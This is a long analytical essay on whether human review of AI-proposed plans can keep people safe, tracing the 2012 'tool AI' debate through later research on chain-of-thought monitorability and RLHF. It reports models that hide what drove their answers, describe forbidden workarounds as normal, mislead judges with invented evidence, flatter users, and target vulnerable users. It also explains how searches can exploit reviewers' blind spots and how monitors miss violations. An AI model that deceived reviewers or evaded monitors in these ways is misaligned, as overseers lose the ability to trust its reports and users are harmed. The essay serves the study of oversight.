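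Developers could also train the AI on toy problems, where they know what each plan does. Armstrong thought this might help but would not guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect humanity's whole future. Similarly, when Karnofsky's users drop steps of the review after a run of successes, those successes do not guarantee that the AI will describe later plans accurately.

Armstrong did allow for spot checks. He thought they made the arrangement better than a free agent but "hardly weighty as a security measure", and some simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose investigators pick *n* claims at random from the AI's reports and study each one until they know whether it is true. If a fraction *p* of all the claims is false, the chance that they find at least one false claim is

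1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a tenth of an AI's claims are false, 30 spot checks will find at least one false claim about 96% of the time, but if only one claim in 10,000 is false, they will find it about 0.3% of the time. Spot checks are therefore a good way to learn how reliable an AI's reports are in general, but a poor way to find a rare false claim that hides a disaster. They are even worse at finding omissions, because a report contains no claim about an effect it leaves out. To find omissions, investigators would have to pick commands from the plan itself and work out their effects.

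Armstrong saw another difficulty with plans that people reject. Karnofsky wanted the AI to show alternatives next to its recommendation. Each description of an alternative is a claim that certain things will happen if people carry out the plan. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so an AI that reasons this way and knows people will reject a plan could claim any result for it and count the claim as true. Armstrong raised this only as a possibility, because people on LessWrong were struggling to define such hypotheticals. Google Maps can estimate the time for a route nobody will drive, since it calculates from the roads and doesn't need to predict the driver's choice. The logical problem therefore affects only systems that take their users' decisions into account. Rejected plans are also hard to check, because nobody carries them out and learns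 whether the descriptions were true.

### Which effects to mention

Even an honest AI would have to decide what to include in its report on a plan. Suppose it has two plans for rescuing the grandmother from the burning house, and one of them would destroy her music collection. If it reports only "your grandmother will be safe" for each plan, both reports are true, but the user can't tell which plan would destroy the collection.

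In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky turned this into a general requirement. The language in which an AI describes effects must not lump together two outcomes that people value very differently. Write *R*(*x*) for the report on an outcome *x*, and *V*(*x*) for how much the user values that outcome. The requirement is then that for any two outcomes *x* and *y*,

if *R*(*x*) = *R*(*y*), then *V*(*x*) and *V*(*y*) are close.

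A report may leave out where the ash falls on the lawn, because that makes almost no difference to *V*, but it must include the music. To tell which details matter, the AI has to know what *V* depends on, and therefore what the user cares about.

A report that lists every effect meets the requirement, since no two outcomes would get the same report, but it would be too long for anyone to finish reading. Yudkowsky also considered requiring the AI to describe all changes of a certain kind, such as changes to files. Its report would then reveal that a plan overwrites everyone's music. But he asked whether the AI should also describe changes to its own internal files. Somebody has to decide which changes to include, and a sensible choice again depends on what people care about. Letting the user ask questions doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody who asks what a plan will do to the house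 wants to hear about the effects on the house that matter to them.

In 2012 it was hard to give a program the knowledge that music is valuable. Language models have since trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and a current one would very probably identify the loss of a music collection as bad. This weakens the example, but the requirement still holds because human writing does not cover effects that nobody has met before. A model may also fail to mention something that it can identify as important.

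### Printing the policy of an idealised agent

Karnofsky's four-step procedure began by printing the best policy in readable form. His example was AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it needs unlimited computing power.

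Yudkowsky objected that AIXI has nothing readable to print. Inside one of its programs, the world might consist of atoms, quantum fields or giant moving paperclips. The programs only need to share the same kind of output, a prediction of the next piece of sensory data, which is a 1 or a 0. AIXI's forecast may combine many programs that represent the world in completely different ways. A printing routine couldn't look up what happens to the grandmother, because no fixed part of the calculation represents her.

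For the same reason, people can't properly tell AIXI what they want. Its formula can maximise anything calculated from its sensory data, but not a feature of the world outside. To show how far researchers were from a solution, Yudkowsky used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, across which a small pattern called a glider can travel. He asked for a system that would make gliders, given unlimited computing power, without fixing beforehand how the system represents its world. In 2012 nobody knew how to specify such a system.

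Yudkowsky accepted that other systems might not share AIXI's difficulties, but he wanted people to examine an equation much more closely before assuming that it does what they want. His objection shows that a system can predict extremely well without containing a description of the world that a person could read, so Karnofsky could not assume that there would be one to print.

Yudkowsky's other objection, to the fixed printing method, applies more widely. He doubted that an AI with alien and superhuman planning could explain itself without considering which statements people would understand or misunderstand. Human teachers do this all the time. But an AI that chooses its words by predicting their effect on the reader is searching for reports that have a certain effect, and Karnofsky had hoped to avoid that search by fixing the method.

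### Interfaces and opaque systems

Karnofsky thought software developers had already solved easier versions of this problem many times, as with the route map in Google Maps. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the builders of the winning Netflix Prize entry could tell why it recommended a particular film.

Neither of them produced evidence about what the builders could see. Even if the builders had used good interfaces to improve the entry, as Karnofsky suspected, they could have done so without being able to explain each of its outputs. They might notice that it rates old comedies too highly and correct this, but still not know why it suggested a particular film to a particular customer. Plan review requires explanations of individual outputs, because people have to decide about one plan at a time.

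Yudkowsky also gave an example that bears more directly on summaries. A computer's operating system constantly assigns memory to different programs. People can understand each of these steps, but the steps happen too fast for anyone to follow more than a tiny fraction. To see only the significant ones, they would need another program to pick them out. An interface is therefore a kind of summary, and somebody has to choose what it shows. The designers of a route map can choose well because they know that drivers mostly care about time, distance and turnings, but nobody has such a short list of what matters in a plan to end human suffering.

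Yudkowsky also complained that the whole discussion relied on the comparison to Google Maps. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its own favourite comparison. The complaint is reasonable, although he had used a comparison himself, the Netflix Prize. Karnofsky asked for detailed examples of existing algorithms that people couldn't develop by inspection and trial. A reader offered cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. Developers of such software try to establish safety first because mistakes are so serious, not because they can't read the code, so the examples support caution more than they support Yudkowsky's point about opacity.

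Some of Armstrong's readers thought he had also assumed too much. In the comments on *Tools versus agents*, one wrote that his objection assumed a system whose long chains of inference were completely opaque to its operators, whereas Karnofsky probably had in mind one that was transparent and much less powerful. The same reader added that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in human-readable form. Another gave the example of spam filters, where nobody can interpret every number but people know how the method works and what to adjust. A third defended Armstrong, arguing that apart from a few simple methods, nearly everything else then in use was even more opaque than that kind of filter.

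Armstrong's assumption has held up well. The leading AI systems are now neural networks with enormous numbers of parameters, which are learned in training rather than written by programmers. Knowing how the training works doesn't explain why a network recommends a particular plan. But the reader who objected to Armstrong had also suggested recording the inner monologue of an AI modelled on a human brain, so that people could monitor its thoughts. Something similar has since become possible by a different method.

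### Written reasoning as a check on the report

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique opportunity for AI safety because people can search the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They added that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. The chain of thought could help people review plans because the model writes it while working out the plan. If it reflects what drove the model's choice, a reviewer can compare it with the model's description of the plan.

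*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out what such text would have to be like. Information should pass from the prompt into the written reasoning, and from there into the answer. This gives three conditions:

- The reasoning is sufficient if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer.
- It is complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer.
- It is necessary if changing it changes the answer.

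The greatest risk for a reviewer is incomplete reasoning, which may look sensible but omit the factor that determined the model's choice. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same question with and without a hint. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

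These percentages probably make written reasoning look worse than it is. Exame also reported that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. A hint also lets a model answer without much reasoning, whereas a complicated plan should need a lot of it, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But the same paper cites evidence that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without such reasoning, though the study used only one kind of hint.

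If the faithfulness of written reasoning depends on how much a model needs it, faithfulness will fall as models learn to do more without writing anything down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how difficult a mathematics problem each model could solve with no written reasoning, rating difficulty by how long problems take a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

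OpenAI also tested how much a reader could learn from the reasoning when nobody had told Astra to hide anything. A second model read the reasoning and answered a question about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a planted influence had changed its answer. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote less and left out evidence the reader needed. Sometimes it wrote nothing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models wrote the same amount.

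The gap did not close on two tests. In one, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. A reader could agree with the whole rationale without learning what had changed the answer. In the other, a coding test, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as a normal way to divide up code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI did not think Astra was necessarily doing this deliberately. Some results favored Astra. A reader who saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the planted influence.

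Giving reviewers the reasoning would still make sense if it helped more often than it misled them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A later test by AISI had the opposite result. In a simulation, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. Exame reported that it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, and the reviewer was a model from the same family, which may have had the same blind spots. This one unexplained result doesn't outweigh the earlier research, but it is evidence against assuming that more explanation helps a reviewer judge better.

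Evidence from 2026 suggests that models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over this text as reassuring, but by September Astra had much better control. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. It called both imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

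Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. The reward most directly targets sufficiency. Even a false rationale can be highly informative about the answer it leads to, so the method may do less for completeness, which reviewers need more.

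Faithful reasoning would expose an AI that knew about the music collection and left it out of the report, but it would not reveal an effect the AI had never considered. If the engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators in the 1930s had published all their notes, a reader would have found nothing about the ozone layer.

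## Why a strong search may pick plans that only look acceptable

According to the selection argument, a strong search that has to satisfy a reviewer may pick a bad plan because its faults are hard to see. The search goes through an enormous number of plans and returns one that a person will approve. That could be a good plan or a bad one whose faults the person won't notice, and a search that covers more plans is more likely to find a bad plan of this kind. The engineers who filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons also overlooked a fault, the damage to the ozone layer, but they hadn't picked those gases because the damage was hard to see.

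The argument requires only two premises, that some harmful plans would pass review and that passing review affects which plan the search returns. It does not assume that the AI dislikes people or intends to deceive them. Karnofsky doubted the second premise, because nothing in a tool's instructions rewards it for deceiving the user. But that premise could still hold if programmers score plans by how the reader reacts, if they score plans by their results (which depend on whether people carry them out), or if they keep changing the program until it produces a plan they like. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others.

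### Scoring a plan by the reader's reaction

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky imagined a user who has asked a planning oracle a dozen questions and has to take every answer on faith. The user adds a requirement to the utility function that plans be understandable. Yudkowsky thought other things would then start to go wrong, and borrowed an example from Viliam Bur, a LessWrong commenter.

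A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The AI replies that it can't be done, that the patient will inevitably die soon, and that its answer is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction of an early death came true. This reply is hard to beat if the criterion rewards accurate predictions, the absence of the disease and a low cost.

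One reader noticed a contradiction in the example. The AI tells the patient that the disease will stay, but the criterion counts the disease as gone. This is easy to fix by having the AI predict only an early death.

Bur's example is a problem for plan review because the patient never gets a plan to approve, and reading the reply is enough to cause the harm. Showing someone a report is already an action, and it comes before any approval. Checking the report against what happens wouldn't help either, because the patient does die soon, as a result of being given the report.

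Yudkowsky also considered other criteria. If the programmers score a reply by how good the user would find the end result, and ignore whether the user has an accurate picture of it, the AI might say something false because acting on the falsehood leads to a result it scores as good. If they score a reply by how happy the user is, the search would favour replies that persuade the user to take drugs.

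All of these criteria measure something about a person, such as what they believe or how they feel. A search can raise the score by finding a better plan or by changing the person, and the criterion doesn't distinguish between the two. Armstrong had found the same weakness in standards for summaries.

Programmers could combine the criteria by requiring a reply to be true, lead to a good result and leave the user content. That would rule out all three failures, provided the definition of a good result includes the patient staying alive. But somebody would then have to specify which results are good and how to weigh accuracy against them, which is most of the work Karnofsky hoped a tool would make unnecessary. Yudkowsky offered to show a neutral judge how any precisely specified criterion would go wrong. Three failures don't establish that every criterion has one, but they are a good reason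 to distrust a criterion that nobody has tried to break.

### Scoring a plan by what people will do with it

A criterion can depend on the reader without mentioning the reader. If it scores plans by their results, and people have to carry the plans out, a plan that people would refuse or abandon scores poorly.

Armstrong's example in *Tools versus agents* is a plan to kill a list of people, starting with Abdul, Beatrice and Claude. An agent could carry this out itself. A tool would need people to do the killing, and they would become suspicious and stop after the first two deaths, even if the tool had disguised the purpose of each step. The plan would therefore be unlikely to work, so the tool would not propose it.

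Armstrong did not find this reassuring. If the search drops every plan that people would stop, the only plans left are ones they can't stop or won't want to stop until it is too late. He concluded that people would in effect be asking the AI for plans that seduce them.

His reasoning is easier to examine with a formula. Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that people approve plan *a* and see it through, and let *U*(*a*) be its score if they do. If an unfinished plan scores zero, the expected score of proposing the plan is

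*q*(*a*) × *U*(*a*).

A plan that would score 100 but has a 1% chance of completion is worth 1. A plan that would score 60 and has a 90% chance of completion is worth 54, so the search ranks it far higher. People may be very likely to complete a plan because it is good and they can tell, or because its faults become apparent only after it is too late to stop. Both kinds of plan have a high *q*, and the formula does not favour the good one.

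Under the formula, such a search ranks a plan higher, other things being equal, if people are less likely to stop it. This supports a slightly weaker version of Armstrong's claim that a tool could produce *only* plans that nobody could stop once they were in motion. A plan that people might interrupt can still come first if it would achieve enough when it succeeds, or if it achieves a good deal before they interrupt it.

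He also pointed out that the AI itself is a resource any plan can use. Using a superintelligent AI is one of the easiest ways to reach almost any goal, so he expected the highly ranked plans to include building another AI with particular motivations or freeing the tool from its restrictions. Reviewers would presumably object to both if they could recognise them, which gives an advantage to versions they can't recognise. A milder and more plausible case is that the search would give higher scores to plans that bring people back to the AI for further advice, even if nobody programmed the AI to want this, because most plans go better when a very capable planner supervises them.

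Armstrong also suggested that an AI that predicts how people will react to its list may change the list in response, which changes the predicted reaction, and so on. The process might settle only when the list has a single item, so attractive that people feel compelled to choose it. He acknowledged that this might not happen, and the argument does not depend on it.

Yudkowsky saw a similar trade-off between an AI that models how its human overseer thinks and looks for plans that person could carry out, and an AI that carries out its own plans. He wanted a specialist to compare the risks of the two before anyone built a planning oracle. A person who reviews plans before they are carried out can refuse them, but the search may then select plans partly by whether that person would accept them.

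### Adjusting the program until a plan passes

An AI that cannot predict people at all may still produce plans that only look acceptable, because the people who run it can select such plans themselves. In Karnofsky's procedure, developers "continue tweaking the program" until a policy looks safe and desirable. Armstrong similarly suggested that people read his long list of killings and lobotomies, correct the AI and ask again, provided they could understand the options and read the list safely.

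Suppose the developers see a plan to release a plague and respond by lowering the score of any plan whose description mentions disease. No plan on the next list mentions disease. The program may now avoid plagues, or it may have described the same plan as a series of orders for laboratory equipment. The list looks cleaner in both cases, so the developers would stop adjusting the program in either. This process can therefore produce a plague plan that is hard to recognise, even though the developers never asked for one.

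Rice farmers have accidentally selected for appearance in this way. They weeded by hand and pulled up the barnyard grass they recognised. The plants they mistook for rice survived and set seed, and over many generations some barnyard grass came to look much like rice. This happened even though the grass had no intentions and the farmers wanted the opposite result.

Whether the same thing happens to developers depends on what they change. Correcting the mistake that made the program misunderstand "prevent suffering" should improve even plans they have never seen, but if they only suppress the outputs they dislike, they learn very little about the other plans. Karnofsky's example of an adjustment, changing the utility that the policy maximises, could be either kind of change.

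As a standard precaution against fooling themselves like this, machine-learning researchers set some test questions aside, don't look at them while they improve a system, and use them once at the end. Developers could likewise keep back a reviewer who takes no part in the adjustments. That person's approval would be much better evidence than that of someone whose objections had shaped the program. But if the new reviewer objects and the developers adjust the program again in response, they need another new reviewer.

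Yudkowsky responded to Karnofsky's procedure in the comments on his own post. He discussed whether anyone could state the goal and read the policy, but not the repeated adjustment.

### How many attempts a reviewer can withstand

A reviewer can be very reliable with ordinary plans and still fail when a strong search chooses the plans. Consider a reviewer who approves 1% of harmful plans and 90% of good ones. Suppose first that a million plans arrive at random and 1% of them are harmful. The reviewer approves 100 of the 10,000 harmful plans and 891,000 of the 990,000 good ones. Only about one approved plan in 9,000 is harmful, so the reviewer's record would look impressive.

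Now suppose that a search tries *n* harmful plans on the same reviewer. If the reviewer's chance of missing each plan is 1%, whatever happened with the others, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

With 100 harmful plans this comes to 63%, and with 1,000 it is above 99.9%. The figure rises because the search gives the reviewer more opportunities to make a mistake, even though they are no more careless.

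It matters a lot where these attempts take place. If people adjust a program and run it again, the reviewer reads every plan. The reviewer has about an 82% chance of rejecting all of the first 20 harmful plans, and ought to stop using the program after reading 20 plans that would cause a catastrophe. If the AI predicts the reviewer's reaction, it can make all the attempts inside its own calculation. The reviewer then sees only one plan, which looks fine, and gets no warning because the hundreds they would have rejected are never shown to them.

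Good plans may pass review too, so a harmful plan that passes won't necessarily be carried out. But suppose that only one of 1,000 plans is good, as might happen when the goal is extremely ambitious or the AI has badly misunderstood it. The reviewer would approve about ten of the 999 harmful plans and would have a 90% chance of approving the good one. If the reviewer reads the plans in random order and stops at the first one that seems acceptable, that plan will be harmful about 91% of the time. The same reviewer, with the same error rate, was almost perfectly safe when good plans were common. We can therefore tell little about how safe the arrangement is from the reviewer's error rate alone, and Armstrong's remark that the nice solutions might not even appear on the list is a serious worry.

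The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent, meaning that missing one harmful plan makes them neither more nor less likely to miss another. Real reviewers have blind spots. Suppose that one reviewer catches every harmful plan except those that do their damage through atmospheric chemistry, and that these make up 1% of harmful plans. The average error rate is still 1%, but the consequences differ:

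- If the search tries 100 variations on a single idea, they all fail or all pass. The chance that one gets through is then 1% and not 63%, so systematic errors can make a narrow search less dangerous.
- If the search can find out what the reviewer misses, it needs only one attempt. Every later plan of the same kind will pass as well.
- A second reviewer with the same education adds nothing, because they miss the same plans.

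The last of these matters in practice because adding reviewers is the obvious remedy. If two reviewers each miss 1% of harmful plans and their errors are independent, both will miss only one harmful plan in 10,000. A search that tried 100 harmful plans would then get at least one past them about 1% of the time, although with 10,000 harmful plans the chance is back to 63%. If the reviewers share a blind spot, two are no better than one at catching the plans that fall within it. A sensible team would therefore choose reviewers who make different mistakes, such as an atmospheric chemist alongside the refrigeration engineers, but it can do this only for fields that somebody has thought of.

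### Choosing the plan with the highest apparent value

Reviewers may also rank plans by how good they look. A plan's apparent value is its true value plus the error in the reviewer's estimate. Choosing the plan with the highest apparent value therefore favours plans that the reviewer greatly overestimates, as well as plans with a high true value. In auctions, economists call a version of this the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the winner is usually the one that most overestimated the amount of oil.

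The size of the effect depends on how the errors are spread. In the simplest case, true values and errors are independent of each other and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If a plan looks better than average by an amount *X*, then the part of *X* that is error will on average be

*X* × *r*² / (*t*² + *r*²),

where *t* is the standard deviation of the true values (a measure of how widely they vary) and *r* is the standard deviation of the errors. If the two are equal, half of the apparent advantage is error.

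This is disappointing but not dangerous. If people choose the best-looking of 1,000 plans, on average it will appear to be 4.6*t* better than an ordinary plan and will really be 2.3*t* better. A perfect judge would have found one 3.2*t* better. The reviewers' errors make their choice worse, but they still do far better than they would by picking at random.

The outcome is quite different if a few errors are enormous. Suppose that in a million plans, one in 10,000 is disastrous and also looks better than every good plan. Somebody who picks a plan at random has a 0.01% chance of picking a disaster. Somebody who picks the best-looking plan is certain to, because all of the hundred or so disasters rank above everything else. A stronger search makes this worse by reaching more of the rare plans, and a weaker one that looked at only 100 plans would miss the disasters about 99% of the time. (Jessica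 Taylor's quantilizer, a later design, limits the search for this reason.)

The selection argument therefore applies to a strong search only if there are plans that the reviewer would badly misjudge and the search can reach them. No such plans exist for solving a Rubik's cube, because nobody can mistake a jumbled cube for a solved one, but Armstrong thought there were a great many for ending human suffering.

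### Whether the AI has to take its reader into account

Armstrong's readers raised an objection close to Karnofsky's original idea. One wrote that a tool only reports which plans would give the highest values of *P*, the quantity the user asked about, and does not choose its output to maximise *P*. Another made a similar point to Bur, saying that a tool would probably choose its answer in one calculation and how to present it in another, so the presentation could not improve the score.

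Karnofsky's loop finishes scoring the actions before there is any report, and the reporting method is fixed. Programmers who keep to that design prevent the search from scoring plans by the reader's reaction, and Bur's patient would get a list of treatments.

They also escape Armstrong's argument about plans that people would stop, but only if the programmers make the AI's prediction function assume that people carry out every step of a plan. Under that assumption, the plan to kill Abdul and the rest gets its full score and appears on the screen, where the reviewer rejects it. If the function instead predicts what would happen if the AI showed people the plan, that plan drops out, and the ones that people would never interrupt move up.

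Programmers may find it hard to let a planner predict people's behavior without also letting it exploit reviewers' mistakes. One commenter used the example of a sturdy bridge. A plan that the builders can't follow won't produce a bridge, so a useful planner has to predict what builders are able and willing to do. The programmers would want it to foresee that workers will give up on an impossible schedule, but not to count it as an advantage that an inspector will overlook a weak joint. They might be able to separate these two uses of prediction when the builders and the inspector are different people, but in Karnofsky's arrangement the people who review a plan may also have to carry it out.

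Another commenter questioned whether programmers would have to add this kind of foresight on purpose. Because the AI's own reports are part of the world and it has a lot of data about itself, a general-purpose predictor might account for the effects of its reports by default, unless somebody prevented it. One countermeasure already proposed was to ask the AI for the answer that would be correct if a random event caused its reply to be thrown away unread. A prediction that comes true only because somebody reads it would then not count as correct.

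Designers could also keep the AI ignorant of people. A reader of Armstrong's post proposed a system that receives only a set of axioms and a statement to prove or disprove. It scores better the sooner it finishes, and its operators reset it after each problem so that it can't accumulate knowledge. Such a system can't predict how people will react, which rules out both Bur's example and Armstrong's. But as someone replied, its usefulness depends on how much it knows about the outside world. Engineering problems would require some physics, and plans for human society would require so much knowledge about people that the protection would be lost.

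Even if the AI has a fixed reporting method, assumes full cooperation and knows nothing about its readers, people who adjust the program and run it again will still keep the version whose plans they like.

A different objection is that the AI will take its readers into account, but that this has an advantage. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* argued that the search would then never return "kill all humans", because the operators wouldn't accept the plan and it wouldn't be effective. The commenter acknowledged that the AI might instead produce misleading plans that people find seductive.

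This applies only to Armstrong's argument about plans that need people's cooperation, and the benefit is small. The search drops terrible plans that people would refuse or stop in time, but review would have caught most of those anyway, so people mainly avoid some reading and an occasional mistake. They also lose a warning. In Armstrong's long-list example, people discover that the AI has misunderstood them because the list is full of horrors. If the search leaves out everything they would reject, the list looks sensible even though the AI still misunderstands them.

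### Models trained on people's approval

In 2012 nobody had a planner strong enough to test any of this. Developers have since trained language models with a similar method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. RLHF resembles Bur's example because the score depends on a person's reaction, and Karnofsky's procedure because the developers keep adjusting. However, the outputs are mostly answers to questions rather than plans to change the world.

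*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (units of text about as long as a short word) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have an independent standard of correctness. Several people, working without a time limit, had settled the right answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem had a set of tests, 34 on average.

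The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests of their own.

Next, 35 people with experience of reading tasks and 10 students who knew Python judged the model's outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements. The table's false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

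| Task and reward | False approvals before training | False approvals after | All wrong judgements before | All wrong judgements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training the model raised people's approval by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The judges were still making an effort, since on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training than before. Even before training, they were much worse than the imaginary reviewer who misses 1% of harmful plans.

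Wen and colleagues also looked at how the wrong answers convinced people. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, which made the mistake obvious. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One judge cited made-up economic statistics from an argument as a reason to agree with it. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. They were also harder to read, so the judges relied more on those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

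Examining the models' internal activity did not make detection easier. The researchers tried a method that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own models it did little better than guessing. Nobody had trained these models to mislead, and the method may have been detecting something that only deliberate training produces.

These were small models from 2023, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and raised serious doubts about the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the training code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. In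 the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

They then repeated the training for one of the three settings, the reading task with the reward from general preferences. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. They did not repeat the evaluation with human judges.

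Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information by design, because real judges often can't check everything either. However, the original paper doesn't mention this limit, which affects what the experiment shows. The critique doesn't change the finding that people in the study accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, or that the effect is as large.

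Missing information can't fully explain why reward rose while accuracy fell in the accidental version, which weakens the case for treating that version as the better model of plan review. The case rests on two resemblances. A reward model without the passage is like a reviewer who lacks the knowledge that a plan depends on, and a model without the passage is like a search that can't find a good plan. In those conditions, sounding right is the only way left to raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing information, being right became the easier way. But they also ran a version with the new model and prompts in which they cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

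The critique explicitly accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and other experiments support this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, all four kinds became substantially more frequent. Paltering is a particular problem for a reviewer who checks a report claim by claim, because every claim may be true.

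Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up after a conversation, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the experiment doesn't establish how often this would happen outside the laboratory. But it shows that models can learn to exploit a weakness that most users don't have. If a developer tested such a model on 20 randomly chosen users, the chance of including at least one vulnerable user would be about 33%.

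A less extreme case occurred in ChatGPT, which millions of people used. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal holding flattery in check. Before the release, the update did well in standard evaluations and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

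The problem remains if an automatic monitor replaces the human reviewer, because a model trained to avoid being flagged may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect.

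## What else must hold before, during and after the review

A reviewer could understand a plan completely and read an accurate report of it, and people could still come to harm. The AI might do damage while working out the plan. The reviewer might have half a minute to decide. After the approval, the AI might do something else. If a person's approval is the only safeguard against a harmful plan, it protects people only when all of the following hold:

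- The reviewer is competent to judge the plan.
- The report describes the plan and its effects faithfully.
- The search does not favour plans for getting past the reviewer.
- Working out the plan does no harm.
- Reading the report does no harm.
- The reviewer has enough time.
- The reviewer is willing to refuse.
- Whoever carries out the plan does what the reviewer approved.
- Somebody can stop the plan if it goes wrong.
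- The user means well.

In 2012, Karnofsky's critics focused mostly on competence, reports and search. The other seven conditions sound more like ordinary management, but people have since tried several of them, and the results are not encouraging.

### Harm before anyone approves

In his emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn proposed a test for anyone who thinks they have designed a safe oracle, which was to explain what it would do with a really hard question, such as whether a particular program will ever stop running. The machine they were discussing might know the laws of physics better than its designers. Tallinn assumed that it would prefer a future in which it had the answer, and that powerful parts of it would work towards that future. More hardware helps with hard questions, so the machine would have a reason to get more if it could. Tallinn wanted the designer to name the mechanism that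 guarantees the computation has no harmful side effects.

Karnofsky replied that the test sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. His own sketch probably passes it, because the program loops through a fixed list of actions using fixed data. If a question were too hard, the program would give a poor answer or run until somebody switched it off. It can't acquire anything as long as the prediction function is just as confined as the loop.

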